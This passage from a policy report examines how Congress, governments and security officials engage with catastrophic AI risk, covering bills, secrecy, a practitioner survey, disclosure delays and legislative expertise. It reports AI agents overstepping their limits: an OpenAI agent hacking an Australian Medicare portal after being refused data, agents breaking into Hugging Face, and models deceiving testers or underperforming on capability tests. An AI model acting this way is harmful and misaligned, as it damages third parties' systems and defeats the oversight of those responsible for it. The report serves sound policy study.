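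The instructions were meant to distinguish the last two. To score high on existential risk, a member had to see AI as a danger to humanity, not just to the United States. On the China scale, a score of 0 meant the member did not treat China as relevant to AI, 50 meant China was one motive among others, and 100 meant it was the only motive. The whole exercise cost a few hundred dollars.

Claude found no substantial statement on any aspect of AI for 151 members, or 28% of Congress. Roe concluded that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and named 21, with a short description of each one's concerns. Sorted by those descriptions, they fall into three groups:

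| Main concern | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a danger to humanity | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Partly or possibly that danger | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mostly or only losing a race with China | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Five of the seven members in the bottom row spoke only about China. One of them, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said that if the United States fell behind, all other risks would "seem tame by comparison". Taking AGI seriously is therefore a poor sign that a member worries about catastrophe. Only about half of the members on the list, or 2% of Congress, clearly did both.

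Even 11 may be too high, because only six of them speak of AI taking over, supplanting humanity or destroying it in the quotations that Roe gives. The Democrat Brad Sherman recalled what happened to the Neanderthals when a more intelligent species arrived. Don Beyer, also a Democrat, said that society could not afford to ignore even a 1 in 1,000 chance of the end of humanity. But Richard Blumenthal is quoted making a general call for urgency, and Josh Hawley is quoted saying that Americanism cannot coexist with "the transhumanist revolution". Both senators have done more than these quotations suggest, so the lower count may reflect Roe's choice of quotations.

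The list also omits Dunn, Johnson and Moulton, although all three had spoken at the hearing seven months earlier. Yet it includes Eric Burlison, a Republican, for saying that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which a person could believe without expecting AGI. Dan Crenshaw is on it because of a podcast he recorded with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023.

Roe acknowledged most of the weaknesses in this analysis. GPT-4o's scores are noisy, and Roe only spot-checked them. Roe checked every quotation in the post, but found at least one small mistake in the wider data. A web search favours members who talk a lot or whom journalists cover often, and it finds only their public statements. The data describe a single moment, so they could not include Crane's question about humanity's destruction, which he asked three months later.

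*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) is a successor to Roe's count and covers the Congress that convenes in January 2027. It was published on 19 November 2026, after the surge of attention in September. Claude graded each member's statements, with an A or a B meaning that the member had taken catastrophic risk seriously. Those grades went to 42 senators and 120 members of the House, or 30% of Congress. Amram checked nearly all the senators' grades but was less thorough with the House, so the Senate figure is more reliable.

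The fifteenfold increase in ten months can't all be attributed to growing concern, because Amram used a different grading scale, also gathered posts from Twitter, and included members who had just been elected. Amram also hopes for legislation in 2027 and might be inclined to read statements charitably. But much of the increase is probably real. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September, warnings from people inside Anthropic that AI could end humanity caused alarm across Congress. Roe's figures no longer describe what members say, but they remain a useful record of how little members had said before.

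### What silence can show

How many members count as silent depends on how much evidence the researcher requires. Roe's search found something substantial on AI for about 384 members. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, which sorted members by their general attitude to the technology, found enough material to classify only 256, fewer than half. The reporter then emailed every member to ask whether the classification was right. Ten agreed to an interview and 38 others sent statements, while about nine in ten did neither. Politicians often ignore reporters' emails, so it would be rash to infer indifference from this.

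A legislator might say nothing about catastrophic AI risk because nobody has explained it to them, because they heard the arguments and found them silly, or because they are privately worried but expect ridicule or see no proposal worth backing. Congress also divides its work among committees, so a member who works mostly on farm policy has few occasions to mention superintelligence. Searching public statements doesn't reveal which of these reasons applies. Asking many legislators to sign the same statement, as campaigners have done in the British Parliament, removes some of the ambiguity, but a refusal to sign can still have several causes.

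When legislators say nothing about catastrophic AI risk, their silence is much stronger evidence that they haven't engaged with it than that they aren't worried. Voters can't hold them to concerns they keep private, and colleagues don't learn that a bill would find support. If many legislators are privately worried, each may also believe that hardly anyone else is. That would help explain how so many could speak up within a few weeks in September 2026, though it is equally possible that they had changed their minds.

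Members can also underestimate how much their colleagues have engaged with AI risks. In February 2026 Sanders told the Senate that he was not aware of anyone in Congress who was even talking seriously about mass unemployment from AI (Congressional Record, 2026). Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner had already introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI, though Sanders may not have considered that serious enough.

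Bills are a better sign of policymakers' commitment than their remarks, which are imperfect evidence of belief. Legislators often tailor their questions to the witness, and a frightening remark gets more coverage than a careful one.

### From bills to laws

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills in the current Congress, included well over 100 bills on 3 August 2026. One had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

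At least four bills on the list deal directly with catastrophic risk or with keeping powerful systems under control:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a programme at the Department of Energy that tests advanced systems and collects data on the likelihood of events such as loss of control.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Moran, would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Secretary of Commerce.
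- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.
- The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

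None of the bills had passed either chamber. The oldest, Hawley and Blumenthal's, went to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September 2025, and its status was still "Introduced" ten months later (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Sherman's proposal is aimed even more directly at loss of control. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* (Office of Rep. Sherman) describes research into how to monitor AI systems for ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and how to prevent all three.

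These bills are a more demanding test of engagement than Roe's list, and they give a somewhat different picture. Three of the four have sponsors from both parties, and Steptoe lists only Moran as a sponsor of the fourth, a reporting bill. Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the most detailed bill, are not among Roe's 21 members, which shows that the list can miss members who draft strict rules on catastrophic risk but have said nothing notable about AGI.

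The four bills stalled, but most bills on any subject fail, so this is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. The AI bills that passed one chamber dealt mainly with more familiar matters, such as deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and help for small businesses. The closest to catastrophic misuse was a bill on terrorists' use of generative AI, which passed the House in November 2025. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess the threat every year but would require nothing of AI developers.

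Broader counts of AI laws are a weak measure of how much policymakers have engaged with catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI found that the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 country, with South Korea second on 17. But the total includes laws on any aspect of AI, and Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. It also counts a large law with several AI provisions only once, so a clause on catastrophic risk inside a defence bill would not show up.

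American states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. Most of this activity was not aimed at catastrophic risk. The largest group of state AI bills that year, a fifth of the total, concerned how public agencies buy and use AI, according to AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. An important exception is a law California passed in September 2025, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The European Union had gone further a month earlier, when its AI Act began to require risk assessments from companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk".

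The US government also once had a rule of this kind, but it rested on an executive order, which is easier to undo than a statute. Joe Biden issued the order in 2023, requiring developers to report on their most advanced models, and Donald Trump revoked it in early 2025.

Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence by mid-September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members of Congress were far from agreement and that Trump still opposed regulation. By December, some members had formed a bipartisan caucus on AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still pending, and members were already discussing what the next Congress might do.

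## National security secrecy and company confidentiality

Speeches, hearings and bills show only what policymakers do in public, so secrecy could make that record misleading. A government might be working hard on catastrophic AI risk in secret, in which case its public silence would be poor evidence of neglect. Officials and companies might also hold alarming evidence that most legislators never see, so that legislators are silent because they do not know about it. And once AI becomes a national security subject, the people who handle it might focus on enemies and weapons and think less about a system that nobody controls. All three could be true at once, but the evidence for each is different.

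### Could governments be engaging in secret?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, shows that a government can keep a very large program secret from its own legislature. The project cost about $2 billion, and the War Department hid the money in vaguely worded parts of the Army's budget. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about a mysterious plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and Truman did. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators that June. Almost everyone else in Congress learned of the bomb when the public did, in August 1945.

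Speeches in Congress in 1944 would have wrongly suggested that American politicians had no interest in nuclear weapons, because the Manhattan Project was secret. In 1942, the project's scientists secretly considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that it could not and continued their work. No one briefed the leaders of Congress about the project until more than a year later.

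AI is much harder to hide, because private companies build the most powerful systems, sell access to them and compete for publicity, and researchers publish the arguments about the dangers. A government could still hide its own assessment of those dangers or its plans for an emergency.

Some government work on AI safety is secret. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, describe a presidential memorandum of October 2024 that made the US AI Safety Institute, then a new office in the Commerce Department, a hub for testing advanced models. The memorandum also allowed the institute to do classified work with the national security agencies. Zelikow and colleagues thought Britain, which had a similar arrangement with its security services, might be further along. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that in August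 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

Governments do engage with AI risk in secret to some extent. The claim that a government has privately understood the danger and has a proportionate plan is much stronger, and the best evidence against it comes from a survey of people likely to know.

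### The survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors from the National Security Council. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a member of the research team as saying that many respondents were still serving.

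The median respondent put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so the median hides a deep disagreement. (The press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), turned this into 33% of respondents expecting a loss of control, which is a different claim.)

Respondents were less pessimistic about what would follow. Most gave a probability below 10% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, though 26% gave a probability of at least 10%. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them must therefore think that AI could escape human control without killing millions of people.

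The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading the world in AI. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to set a limit. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both this question and the one about the probability of a catastrophe. Of those, 45% chose a higher range for the probability than for the most risk they would accept, and 16% chose the same range for both. The survey's most quoted result, that 61% put the risk at or above the level they accept, combines these two groups. They total about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample. Because the answers were ranges, some of the 16% may have thought the risk slightly below their limit.

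The written answers are more direct evidence on whether there is a hidden plan. Respondents said that no framework, threshold or process exists for deciding how to act on a warning sign of lost control. One wrote of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." The written questions were optional, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many respondents described this gap. But the multiple-choice answers are consistent with it. Asked for the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks.

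The chapter on policy mostly records what respondents want the government to do. On speed versus safety, 38% wanted an even balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Asked what would reduce catastrophic risk, 74% rated testing and evaluation of models as effective, and international coordination came last. Only 10% would prioritise developing systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although the leading companies are trying to build them. Nothing in these answers suggests that respondents knew of a serious programme already under way.

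The survey is fairly strong evidence against the existence of a broad, well-rehearsed plan, since many of these people would have had to help carry it out. It is very little evidence against a small secret plan. An official who knew of a classified plan could not describe it in a survey, and the managers of a secret programme would keep most of their colleagues out of it, as the Manhattan Project's did. Officials also lose their access when they leave. But a small secret plan would still leave most officials without instructions in an emergency. The survey also closed before the AI security incidents of July 2026, and governments may have done more since.

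The survey has other weaknesses. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work, and one of its staff used the launch event to recommend policies, including detailed talks with China. These facts are a reason to be careful with the probabilities but matter less for the statement that no mechanism exists, although worried people may also be quicker to call a government unprepared.

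### Who may see a classified finding

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for knowledge that would be a real help to someone building a nuclear weapon. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models that it does not publish the results, and that the agency gives even the company only high-level measures and guidance.

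Officials classify such a finding by how much damage its release could do. Another official can read it only with a security clearance, a signed promise of secrecy and a need to know it for their work. Members of Congress do not need a clearance, because their office makes them eligible, but they have no general right to see everything. The executive branch has a lot of control over whom it briefs. Intelligence findings normally go to the two intelligence committees, and the most sensitive may go only to a handful of leaders. The Senate commerce committee, which received Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing advanced AI, is not among the first to be told.

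Congressional aides, unlike members, need security clearances to see classified material. A member who gets access may have to read the document in a guarded room, without a phone, and leave any notes behind. The member then can't discuss it with the aide who drafts their AI bills unless that aide has the right clearance. Fewer legislators have access in Britain, where the Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports before the rest of Parliament sees them.

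Using a classified finding in debate is even harder. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But each chamber can punish its own members, and one who reveals secrets risks losing a committee seat and access to future briefings. The Senate intelligence committee can lawfully vote to release information, and the full Senate can decide if the president objects, but senators have very rarely tried this.

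A member of Congress who has seen something alarming can therefore only give a warning that nobody else can check. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned colleagues that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. When Americans found out how, he said, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not say what the interpretation was, and the Senate voted to extend the powers in question. Two years later Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and in 2015 Congress voted to end the practice. A warning about AI would be even less persuasive without the details, since other members would want to know what the system had done and under what conditions.

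Still, classification can't explain much of why policymakers have neglected loss of control. The main arguments are all public, and legislators could read them in 2023 without a security clearance. Officials have the strongest reason to classify evidence about misuse, because the details of a pathogen or a weapon could help an attacker. Reports that a model deceived its testers are much less dangerous to publish, and companies have published quite a few.

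### What companies know, and when they tell governments

AI companies see most evidence about loss of control before any government does, because they train the models and test them first. A legislator hears of an incident only if someone at the company notices it, managers decide to report it, and whoever receives the report sees that it matters and passes it on. In 2026, there were delays at each of these steps after a breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

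OpenAI asked one of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products. An outside body that tested only public products would therefore never have encountered it.

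| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past training and testing runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
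| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, reveals it at the United Nations | 96 |

OpenAI did not disclose the incident for at least 29 days after recording it. But up to 54 days had passed before the company had any record of it, so more of the delay may have come from failing to look than from choosing not to disclose. A law requiring prompt disclosure would not have shortened the earlier delay unless it also required companies to monitor their internal models.

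The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. The emails and messages became public only in late November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

Once the breach was public, politicians engaged quickly. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The government set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety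 law in 2027.

Something similar had happened in Washington that summer. In July, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and within two weeks the leaders of a House subcommittee asked for a briefing. By late August, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Both cases suggest that when companies delay disclosure, policymakers engage later. They are not evidence that companies are hiding something much worse.

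The legal duty to disclose is still narrow. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law as passed, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, but the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified under either. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so most legislators would see only an anonymised annual summary.

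Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared three voluntary reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute published in July and August 2026, and found that they varied greatly in detail and rigour.

### Whistleblowers

Employees could tell legislators what their company has not told them, but they may lose their jobs or money if they do. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the agreements. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal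 conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

In May 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to try to close this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Someone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to federal court, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill had not become law by August 2026.

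California already protects some employees, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who came across a problem outside their own duties might not be covered.

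People who work on classified tests have a different route for reporting problems. A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. The information then reaches a few legislators who, like Wyden, can't repeat it in public.

Better protection would probably bring out more evidence, but it is hard to say how much that would affect engagement. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a public letter warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to control it. In response to warnings from inside Anthropic that September, one House Democrat said that members should "act with urgency", Solender reported. The central claim, that AI could end humanity, had been in print for years, so members seem to have reacted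 more to who was making it than to any secret information.

### When a closed door helps

Private briefings can also make legislators more engaged. In June 2026 Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, attended a closed demonstration of Claude Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and it did. It then found and repaired the same weakness. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he said afterwards, according to The News International's *It's scary* (2026).

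Garbarino then described how an attacker at home might turn off a gas pipeline or raise the level of chlorine in a town's water. In Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026), he guessed that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on. Because the demonstration was private, Anthropic could show him something it would hardly want to show publicly. He could still talk to reporters about it, which the rules for a classified briefing would have prevented.

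One alarmed chairman is weak evidence of a general effect. A company that gives a private demonstration also chooses what members see, and there may be nobody in the room to challenge it. According to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 26 House members founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, and it plans briefings for lawmakers by independent experts and government officials as well as developers. Hearing from people outside the companies should help lawmakers judge what companies show them, though the caucus's members presumably joined because they were already interested in the subject.

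### Why security officials find misuse easier to recognise

Garbarino's fears were all about misuse, as one would expect from someone who oversees homeland security. Security agencies usually judge a threat by asking who the adversary is, what they can do and what they intend. These questions are easy to apply to a terrorist using a chatbot, but a model that escapes its developers by accident has no foreign government or terrorist group behind it, and it may not be clear which agency should deal with it.

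The survey gives this idea some support. When asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, while 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. The question's wording may have encouraged them to think of enemies, and gradually ceding agency is only one form of losing control. Official mandates have a similar emphasis. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it told the institute to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

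But a focus on security can still include loss of control. Zelikow and colleagues, whose essay is mostly about hostile states and other enemies, wrote that the US government would be responsible for assessing two kinds of threat, one of which was loss of control of a "misaligned, highly capable model". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute still funds research on keeping AI systems under control. The British government had already written in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI that is not aligned with human values.

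Practitioners also worry about losing control when the danger resembles an accident they already plan for. The military risk that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. Those who answered the questions on nuclear weapons feared a false warning during a crisis more than a deliberate attack, and 96% of respondents said only humans should decide to use such weapons. They could draw on decades of experience with false alarms, but there is much less experience with AI systems that work against their operators. Several respondents thought their colleagues did not take that possibility seriously enough.

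That may be changing as such systems cause real incidents. When George Whitesides announced the new House caucus he co-chairs, he listed loss of control alongside catastrophic misuse and threats to national security, Smalley reported. He cited the July 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which no enemy had ordered.

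## Technical knowledge inside legislatures and ministries

A lack of technical knowledge could help explain why policymakers have engaged so little with arguments about catastrophic AI risk. Most of the evidence about these risks is public, but a legislator who reads it may not be able to tell whether it is important. Legislatures do have few technical staff, though it is much less clear that more knowledge would have made their members more worried.

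### From a research paper to a legislator

If researchers report in a long technical paper that some AI models hold back on tests of dangerous abilities, few legislators will read it. An analyst at a think tank, a lobbyist or a campaign group has to summarize it in a page of plain English, and an aide then decides whether that page is worth the legislator's time. The legislator may read two sentences about it before a hearing and ask one question. For the finding to become a legal requirement, somebody has to specify which models the requirement covers, what counts as an adequate test, and who checks the results.

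Research findings often lose detail on their way to legislators. A finding about some models in an artificial setting can become a claim that AI hides its abilities from its makers, which is more alarming but also easier for a sceptical witness to rebut. Many findings probably get no further than the aide, who has little time. A member of the US House of Representatives can employ at most 18 permanent staff, many of whom spend their time helping constituents. The aide who handles technology usually handles several other subjects too. Senators typically have a few dozen staff. In Britain, an MP often has between two and five staff for all their work, and members of the House of Lords get no staff allowance.

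Few legislative staff have technical training. About a decade ago Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, was setting up TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices. He said he had found only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. The true number was probably higher, since Moore was trying to fix the shortage and could count only the people he found. But even if he missed nine out of ten, there would have been only about one technically trained staffer for every eight members of Congress.

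An aide who can't judge a claim needs to know whom to call. The American Institute of Physics reported that interviewees in a 2019 study of Congress's science advice wanted a standing roster of experts, because they were relying on contact lists kept by individual offices. An aide without a good list will probably call someone who has already been in touch, and companies and campaign groups make sure they have been. For example, Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) includes a one-page cheat sheet on which congressional committees deal with AI. The institute evidently thought that congressional staff needed help understanding the structure of Congress as well as the technology.

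### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have more experts of its own. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees too often took advice on scientific programmes from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for independent advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA had about 200 people and produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. Its assessments set out several policy options and left the choice to Congress.

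In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to shrink the government stopped funding Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had cost a little over $20 million a year. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, argued that other agencies could do the same work. Critics also considered OTA slow, since a report could take 18 months or more, and some thought it biased. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had praised the office's independence in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later replied that OTA could see the technology would not work as claimed and had reported that.

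A new expert body on AI could easily have the same problem. If it told Congress that a technology the president was promoting was dangerous, the president's allies would have a reason to call the body partisan, even if its warning was correct.

The House wanted other agencies to take over any of OTA's work that was still necessary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and announced plans to reach 140. Even with 140 analysts, the office would be smaller than OTA, and it has to cover every area of science. The British Parliament has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. It has roughly a dozen scientific advisers and is best known for four-page briefings, some of which doctoral students write during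 three-month placements.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in a 2019 bill, but the final act left it out. In October 2026 five members introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology in its place. One of them, Bill Foster, said that for years Congress had "not been adequately prepared to engage with complex technical issues" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026).

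According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. The bill doesn't specify funding. The deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness. Two weeks is enough time to explain how a company tests its models, but probably not to find out whether the tests work. Engineers on leave from AI companies would know current systems well, but many would expect to return to their employers.

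Conservatives still have doubts about OTA's model and its political baggage, according to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office would last only if members got into the habit of bringing it their questions early. If so, legislatures lack expertise partly because legislators aren't interested in it, since a legislator who doesn't think AI could cause a catastrophe has little reason to ask an expert how to prevent one.

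### Does knowledge make legislators worry?

Several of the members of Congress who speak most about the dangers of AI have some technical training. Foster worked as a physicist at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory. Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer began studying for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. One might conclude from these examples that people who understand AI worry about it.

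The link between technical training and concern about catastrophe could have explanations other than the training itself. Beyer enrolled because he was already interested in AI. Journalists and campaigners look for members with relevant degrees, so those members' concerns are easier to find. Members with scientific backgrounds are also more likely to want seats on committees that discuss AI. All three members are Democrats, and three people are too few to separate the effect of training from that of party. A better test would start with every member who has a technical background and count how many have said nothing about catastrophe.

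Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, complicates the pattern. In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers of AI would not come from evil robots. His technical knowledge seems to have gone along with less fear of machines taking over. Yet he later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which has strict rules on catastrophic risk. His knowledge may have helped him more in drafting rules than in judging how much to fear AI.

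Other members worry without such training. Brad Sherman, who compared humanity's position to the Neanderthals', is a lawyer and accountant. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, was an activist against gun violence before he entered Congress. At the House roundtable in April 2026, Frost imagined Congress failing to set rules and finding ten years later that "the house is on fire", according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Frost said he had no faith in Congress to act, and more technical staff would not necessarily change that.

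Technical knowledge also doesn't easily explain the timing of the surge in concern. Many members of Congress became alarmed within a few weeks in September 2026, and they can't have learned much machine learning in that time. When Senator Ruben Gallego called for a new committee that month, his office pointed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher and to another Anthropic scientist's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity within a decade. Gallego wrote that Congress did not need to "resolve every disagreement among experts about timelines or probabilities" before responding (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Members seem to have trusted the people giving the warning without being able to check it themselves.

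Expertise is still useful. Legislators who can't judge a technical claim have to decide whom to believe, and the researchers who know most about AI disagree widely about the danger. Technical knowledge probably matters more once a legislator has decided to act. For example, a bill that requires a "kill switch" does little good if nobody has specified what should happen to copies of the model running on someone else's computers.

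### The government's AI institutes

Governments have built up technical staff faster than legislatures have. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government set up in 2023. It reported having more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. It tests leading models, sometimes before their release, and studies how to make safeguards harder to defeat and how to keep AI systems under control. But it is not a regulator, so companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can't stop them from releasing a model.

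The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, has far less money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. That June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman also supported more money. Obernolte withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call.

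The centre's work on standards is voluntary too. A Senate bill described by the Senate Commerce Committee would authorise it to promote voluntary standards and would create places to test AI with the national laboratories. Most of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 considered testing effective. The centre could tell legislators how to test AI well, but it could not inform them about a model that a company had decided not to share.

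Both institutes belong to the executive branch, so they mainly advise ministers and officials. A backbench MP or a junior member of the House can read what they publish or question their staff at a hearing, but can't assign them work. The executive can also change the institutes' focus, as both governments did in 2025. Before creating OTA, members of Congress made a similar complaint that the executive had the experts and Congress had to take a great deal on trust.

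### Fellowships and the people who fund them

Fellowships put experts into legislators' offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. TechCongress recruits people with computing experience, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, places people who know about AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows usually stay for about a year, and outside funders pay most or all of the cost, which makes fellows attractive to a member of Congress with 18 staff.

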